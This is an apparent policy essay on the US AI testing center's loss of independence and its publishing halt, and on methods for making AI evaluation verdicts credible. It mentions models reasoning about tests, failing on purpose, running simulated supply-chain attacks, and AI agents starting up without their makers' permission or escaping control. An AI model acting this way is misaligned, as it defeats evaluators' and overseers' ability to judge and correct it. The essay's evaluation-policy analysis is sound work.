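The Commerce Department created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". People expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted.

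In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run the center. He was out after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House intervened to remove him, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official says the department decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his paperwork.

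One could reasonably object to Burns because he would have been evaluating his last employer and its competitors. But the department did not raise that objection publicly, and it must have known where he had worked when it picked him. The center's staff would also have taken his removal as a warning that they could lose their jobs over a connection with the wrong company.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. An official then said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In April the department's spokesman had announced him as the "next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

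Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, when ABC News published the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the lead in testing AI models for hacking ability. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three main provisions on testing:

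- The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.
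- Nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

The order does not mention the testing center, and NIST is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for informing the public. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model or specify new money for the work, and that companies could decline to take part.

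The NSA's role recalls the Dual EC affair, when NIST deferred to the agency on a standard that the agency had a motive to weaken. There is good reason to involve the NSA, which knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone. But it also breaks into foreign computers, and in April it was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Because the NSA wants to use such models, it is not a neutral judge of whether to restrict them.

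### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Asked about the report, a White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

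The order does not require the pause. It deals with hacking ability, while the center's latest published evaluation also covered mathematics, science and prices.

The explanation has also weakened with time. The order gave agencies until August 1 to set up the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework, but in November the center still wasn't publishing. In May, before the order, the Commerce Department had also taken down the part of its website that described the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the department gave no reason.

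NIST remained partly involved in AI testing. In July it launched a separate platform to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### Restricting Anthropic's models and delaying OpenAI's

In mid-June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. It was the government's most drastic step yet against an AI company. The center was part of Lutnick's department and seems to have tested the model at issue only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence.

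More senior officials had greater influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was Amazon's contact when it raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Fall held technical meetings with the company and with officials. The center also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

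The center published nothing about these models, so the public can't tell whether its tests supported the restrictions. Either the government had evidence for a severe measure and kept it private, or Anthropic lost access to its customers for some other reason.

### The Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the White House

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The center could have monitored it, but without public reports, outsiders would still have to trust the companies and the government.

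Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By September 30, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name did not limit the center to testing machines more intelligent than people.

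On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar".

Eight days later, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the same report, adds that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

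On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts differ on how formal the change was, but a White House official had defended the plan to The Information, so there is little doubt that the administration wanted closer control.

### What Congress has asked

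Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, supporting the NSA's role but asking them to let the center keep publishing "to the extent possible". Kratsios has told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Bills in the House would write the center into law and raise its budget.

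In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick about the center's lack of a permanent director and why it had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). This gap may have a different cause from the halt, because the May evaluation of V4 Pro already had no section on censorship.

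Democrats, who could do little more than write letters while in the minority, won both houses of Congress in the November elections. When they take control in January 2027, they will be able to subpoena documents and call hearings on the halt. The elections had not visibly changed anything at the center when the Associated Press reported on it days later.

### Arguments over the new arrangement

Security is a serious reason to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model helped someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid could be dangerous, and naming the most capable model would tell criminals which one to try. Classified testing also lets the center use intelligence about real attacks. These reasons justify withholding particular details, but a report can omit such details and still give results, as the report on V4 Pro did when it gave a hacking score without describing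 hacking methods.

The White House official said the move was meant to improve coordination, telling The Information that problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. The events of June support this to some extent. Several senior officials were competing to set policy, and the center's tests apparently had little influence. An evaluator that reports to the people in charge is more likely to influence their decisions.

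However, the same people can then more easily influence the evaluator. The Red Book advised agencies to separate the question of how dangerous something is from the question of what to do about it. If Cairncross and Kratsios help decide how the government treats a model and also supervise the staff who test it, they can press for results that suit a decision they have already made. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

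Closeness to the White House might also bring the center money, which it needs to test more thoroughly. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and a loan from a government technology fund raises this year's total to about $15 million. But by November there was no sign that the new arrangement had increased the budget, and a center that depends on White House favor for its money would find it harder to publish bad news.

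Moving the center away from the White House would not by itself make it neutral. The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center elsewhere for that reason.

### Were findings hidden or altered?

The evidence that the administration hid findings is strong. It stopped the center's public reports and removed the description of its agreements. In early November, Cairncross's office also declined to give key documents on the voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The refusal came despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

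There is no public evidence that anyone altered a finding. None of the unnamed officials quoted in the press has alleged that anyone changed a score, rewrote a conclusion or told testers what to find. Critics told the Associated Press only that findings could be altered or muted. Budd's letter also makes it less likely that officials wanted only to bury results that embarrassed American companies, because they could have done that and still let the center publish about Chinese models, which an important Republican senator wanted.

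A general halt still deprives the public of information. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the suspect evaluator, that one model in five is dangerous. Suppose also that a center free to publish would warn the public of 60% of the dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, it would not warn about the 800 safe ones and 80 of the dangerous ones. A model without a warning would therefore have an 80/880, or about 9%, chance of being dangerous. Once officials forbid all reports, no model gets a warning, so the chance goes back to 20%.

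Selective publication would be worse, because if the White House began approving reports one at a time, readers would have to guess which ones it had held back. The Commerce Department's new integrity policy, which covers NIST, no longer forbids officials from suppressing findings for political purposes.

The halt also makes it much harder to discover whether anyone alters findings in the future. Argentina's statistics office had to publish its false inflation rate, so economists could check it against prices in shops. If someone changed one of the center's unpublished scores, the developer might notice a conflict with its own tests, but it would have little reason to complain if the change made its model look safer. If the developer said nothing, the public would probably have to rely on a whistleblower.

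## Making verdicts on dangerous AI capabilities believable

While the US testing center kept its results private, its British counterpart went on publishing. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside Britain's science and technology department, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. No American or British law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. As the report shows, "certifying" a model in late 2026 means that the company rates the model's danger on the company's own scale, and outside evaluators, if given access, support or dispute the rating.

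### AISI's test of two OpenAI models

OpenAI gives its top rating for hacking ability, "Critical", to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating on November 17. AISI had tested a pre-release version the week before, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

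The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to an invented company that does sensitive research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research systems' main administrator. AISI had planted a weak spot for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy.

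| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only a 5% chance of winning all 12 runs.

AISI listed many limits. It had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, nobody was defending the network in real time, and one important Windows protection did not work in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

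The router mistake weakens part of the evidence for the rating. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI said its results supported "Critical", citing the criterion about start-to-finish attacks, but also said the models had effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within and weaker evidence that they can get in. Outsiders can argue about this only because AISI disclosed its error. AISI plans to test entry and takeover separately.

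Irregular, a private testing company, had reached a milder conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It judged that the model could threaten real systems but had not managed to attack "fully hardened targets". Both results may be right, because evaluators can mean different things by "hardened" and Zero Energy lacked the latest security patches.

AISI's agreement with OpenAI is weak evidence of its independence, because OpenAI had already given the model the worst possible rating. A finding that OpenAI had understated the danger would have been better evidence. But AISI has published less convenient results. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects and created fake identities (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). None of these findings hurt British ministers, who have the most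 power over AISI.

### Private evaluators and the companies they depend on

Some of the most detailed outside reviews come from METR, an American nonprofit. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. Its review was more useful than a simple endorsement because it assessed the company's argument separately from the model's danger.

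METR also examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their makers' knowledge or permission. The companies gave it their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to shut down. The report did not need the companies' approval.

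The companies had other ways to influence the report. Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, and each could remove its own confidential information. METR mentioned those removals only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgment. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so its main weakness is that it depends on them for access. It deserves credit for admitting this influence, but readers can't tell how much its caution changed the report.

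Companies can also decide not to invite outside reviewers. Anthropic has a trust that may request an outside review of its risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

### Why AI verdicts are hard to check

Anyone with the program could check the seeds of NIST's elliptic curves, and publishing the program endangered nobody. But a full account of how GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy would teach readers how to hack.

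Publishing a test can also ruin it. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US center. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a Scale executive explained that the company withholds the data so that models cannot learn the answers. Argentina's statistics office kept its list of shops secret for a similar reason. In both cases, secrecy protects the measurement but also prevents outsiders from repeating it.

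Rerunning the test would be cheap, since a dozen attempts at Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. But AISI took five months to build the network, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Anyone repeating the work would also need a version of the model without safeguards, which only OpenAI can provide.

AI verdicts go out of date quickly as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and by November a newer OpenAI model was winning every time. NIST spent almost eight years on its contest for new encryption standards. An AI evaluator that took even one year would be reporting on a model that few people still used. The product can also change between test and release. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after AISI tested it.

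Finally, a model may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, has sections on "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time.

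Reassuring test results are harder to trust than alarming ones. A model can fail on purpose, or behave well because it detects signs of a test, but it cannot fake a successful attack. As in NIST's encryption contest, a successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one.

### What happened to the UN weapons inspectors

In Iraq, the United Nations faced a similar mix of secrecy, dependence on the party it was inspecting, and suspicion of spying. After the Gulf War of 1991, it created the Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile weapons. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, and because Iraq hid a lot, it also relied on intelligence agencies for information. It did its main job well. UNSCOM and the UN's nuclear inspectors found weapons programs that went far beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected,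 according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, to spy on Iraq. *The Washington Post* added in March that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and the reports gave it evidence. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never returned.

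In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspectors worked for the UN, and a small share of Iraq's oil export revenue paid for it, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. Governments could give it intelligence, but under the plan described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only". A panel had also advised the commission to restrict its public comments to facts and leave political judgments to the Security Council, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry.

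| UNMOVIC's rule | Equivalent for AI evaluators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors work only for the UN | No staff on loan from AI companies or spy agencies | Many of the experts work there |
| Intelligence flows in, never out | No passing of attack methods to agencies that hack | Defenders need to hear about the flaws |
| Iraqi oil money pays, but Iraq does not control it | A compulsory charge on developers | Only a legislature can impose one |
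| Diplomats and experts advise the chairman | A board that includes rival interests | Members may leak secrets or block work |
| Public comment sticks to facts | Evaluators report abilities, and others decide on release | Ratings such as "Critical" mix fact and judgment |

The one-way rule is the most relevant and probably the hardest to copy. AISI said the OpenAI models did original security research during the test. An agency that hacks would value the new techniques, and NCSC, which reviewed the network's design, is part of Britain's electronic spying agency. A workable rule would let evaluators report a flaw to the company that can fix it but not let them give intelligence agencies early access.

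The staffing rule could exclude people with valuable experience. According to de Messieres's report on a forum at the Washington Institute, a US think tank, some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced inspectors out of the new commission. Blix resisted and kept some of them. An AI evaluator that refused to hire anyone who had worked at a major developer would similarly look more independent but have less expertise.

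AI evaluators lack UNMOVIC's most important advantage, which was access that the inspected party could not easily refuse. The Security Council had demanded that Iraq open any site, and the United States was threatening war if it refused. By late January 2003, Blix's inspectors had made about 300 visits to more than 230 sites. AI evaluators usually see only what the developer agrees to show them.

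Even so, UNMOVIC failed to persuade the United States, the audience that mattered most. Its rules reassured countries suspicious of American spies, but not Americans who suspected that the UN was too soft on Iraq. In November 2002, British officials worried about compromising UNMOVIC's independence but also thought it needed to "bolster its credibility with some in the US", according to the Iraq Inquiry. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Americans then searched for themselves and found none either.

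### What a second evaluator adds

If one audience distrusts the American evaluator and another distrusts the British one, the obvious remedy is to use both. How much this helps depends on whether the same pressure could capture both evaluators.

In the earlier example, with one product in five dangerous, a "safe" verdict from an evaluator as likely captured as honest left an 11.9% chance of danger. (An honest evaluator was right 95% of the time, and a captured one always said "safe".)

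Suppose a second, equally suspect evaluator also says "safe", and whether one evaluator is captured doesn't affect whether the other is. A dangerous product has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 chance of passing each evaluator, and a 0.525² = 0.276 chance of passing both. A safe product has a 0.975 chance of passing each and a 0.951 chance of passing both. Of 1,000 products, about 55 dangerous and 761 safe ones pass both, so the chance that a product passing both is dangerous falls to 6.8%.

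If the same people would capture either both evaluators or neither, a dangerous product passes both slightly more than half the time. About 100 dangerous products and 761 safe ones pass both, so a product that passes has an 11.6% chance of being dangerous, and the second verdict has added almost no information.

| Audience's view of the two evaluators | Chance that both are captured | Danger after two "safe" verdicts |
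|---|---|---|
| The same people would capture both | 50% | 11.6% |
| Capture of each is independent | 25% | 6.8% |
| Exactly one is captured, but nobody knows which | 0% | 1.3% |

The bottom row is the most useful. If the audience can be sure that no single interest controls both evaluators, two "safe" verdicts are as good as one from an evaluator that everybody trusts, even though one of the two is worthless. Evaluators with opposing patrons can be more convincing together than two that claim to be neutral.

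Whether evaluators use the same methods matters less here than whether they answer to the same people. If the two honest evaluators used identical tests and always made the same mistakes, the middle figure would rise only from 6.8% to 6.9%. Shared methods would matter more if the tests were poor, or if a model recognized them and misled both evaluators.

### Methods in advance and results under seal

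An evaluator can make its verdict harder to manipulate by publishing its method before the test. The Red Book recommended this for chemicals, and medical researchers have tried it. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 had found a benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials did. Better treatment of the comparison groups may explain some of the drop, but researchers could also no longer choose a favorable main outcome afterwards.

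AI evaluators have the same freedom. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at an attack will fail a single attempt 90% of the time, but will fail all of 30 attempts only 4% of the time. An evaluator could honestly report "it did not succeed" after one attempt or "it succeeded" after thirty. Evaluators should publish the number of attempts, the tools, the budget and the result that counts as dangerous before testing.

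An evaluator can publish these rules without publishing the tasks, which addresses the usual objection that developers would train their models for the test. A better objection is that testers may discover a new way to elicit a model's capabilities during testing and should not have to ignore it. They could use it and label the result as a departure from the plan.

When a result is too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can seal it. It adds a long random number to the report, puts the report through a hash function, and publishes the short output, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. When it releases the report later, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether even one character has changed. Without the random number, if the report contained only "safe" or "dangerous", outsiders could hash both words and see which one matched.

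A seal prevents later tampering, but it does not show that the original was honest. An official could also refuse to open it. The evaluator would therefore have to announce the opening date in advance and seal the scores separately from the attack methods. It could release the scores once newer public models had made them harmless and keep the methods secret for longer. Sealing would suit the US center, where no outsider could currently detect an altered score.

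### Cleared reviewers and protected directors

Outsiders with security clearances could check secret results sooner. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable experts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

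The proposal would catch technical errors and deals well with pressure from companies, but it does little about pressure from the government. These centers depend on government contracts, many from the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so a skeptic would put the pair near the top row of the table above. An additional reviewer chosen by the opposition party in Congress would help more, because any bias that reviewer had would probably be in the opposite direction.

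Evaluators could also have directors with fixed terms, though a fixed term did not save the head of the labor statistics bureau. A term protects a director much more if the law also requires a good reason for dismissal, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a rule for the head of the consumer finance agency. The Court was worried about a single official having broad power to enforce the law, so a director who only ran tests might have a better case. A fixed term would at least have made it obvious that something unusual had happened when the US center went through three directors in a few months.

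Congress could go further and separate testing from decisions about release. In 1974 it took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department so that accident investigators would not work for the people whose rules they might criticize. The board can only make recommendations, and regulators reject some of them, but it publishes them and expects a public answer. That is a good model for AI testing. The White House argued that the center should be brought closer because distant evaluators get ignored, which does happen. Requiring officials to answer each finding in public would give the evaluator influence without giving those officials control over it.

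### Who pays the evaluator

The best-known dispute over who funds evaluators concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role.

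Epoch apologized for the late disclosure and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, below the score OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But people who had just learned of the funding had reason to suspect cheating. Epoch could have avoided much of this suspicion by naming OpenAI as the funder from the start.

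Even prompt disclosure has limits. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

A stronger remedy is to change who chooses and pays the evaluator. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%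 at these plants, which also polluted less.

Private AI auditors could work the same way. AVERI, a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of audit, from brief tests with limited access to checks so thorough that rival countries could rely on them. Readers could learn from the level how much an auditor saw, which they can't learn from a bare "passed". The levels would not stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories apparently could. Random assignment would prevent that, but it requires more qualified auditors than now exist and a law that makes developers give access to whichever auditor they are assigned.

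AI companies might instead police one another through a *self-regulatory organization*, an industry body with power over its members. American nuclear operators founded one after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors know the business, and operators listen because an accident at any plant would hurt them all. But it keeps its plant ratings confidential, so it can make plants safer without giving the public much reason to believe they are safer. An AI version would have the same problem and might also write rules that suited its largest members. The system for American stockbrokers is a better model because they must join their industry's regulator, which a government agency oversees.

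### Joint tests and European rules

Governments already cooperate on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU published agreed practices for automated tests in February 2026. Agreeing on methods is easier than agreeing on a verdict. In the same announcement, NIST said the US center would keep using the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

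A joint test can be most convincing when the evaluators work for rival governments, even if each openly serves its own country's interests. A test run by the United States and Britain, which are close allies, would persuade few people in China. A test that included Chinese experts would persuade many more, but neither the American nor the Chinese government would want to show the other how its best models attack networks. They could more easily run separate tests under the same published rules and compare the scores.

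International testing has a more immediate benefit if each partner may publish on its own. In December 2026, when the American center was publishing no evaluations, the public could still read about the hacking abilities of two American models because Britain's AISI had tested them. Such testing depends on access that American companies could withdraw at any time.

The European Union has gone furthest towards making access compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, test it, appoint independent experts to help, and fine companies that refuse. Under a code of practice from July 2025, developers should also bring in qualified outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

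The code has two large exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies send the full reports to the Commission but need to publish only summaries, and in some cases not even those. The developer also normally picks the evaluator, as the factories did in Gujarat. The Commission could fix this without a new law by using its power to appoint experts and choosing them from countries and institutions with no common patron.
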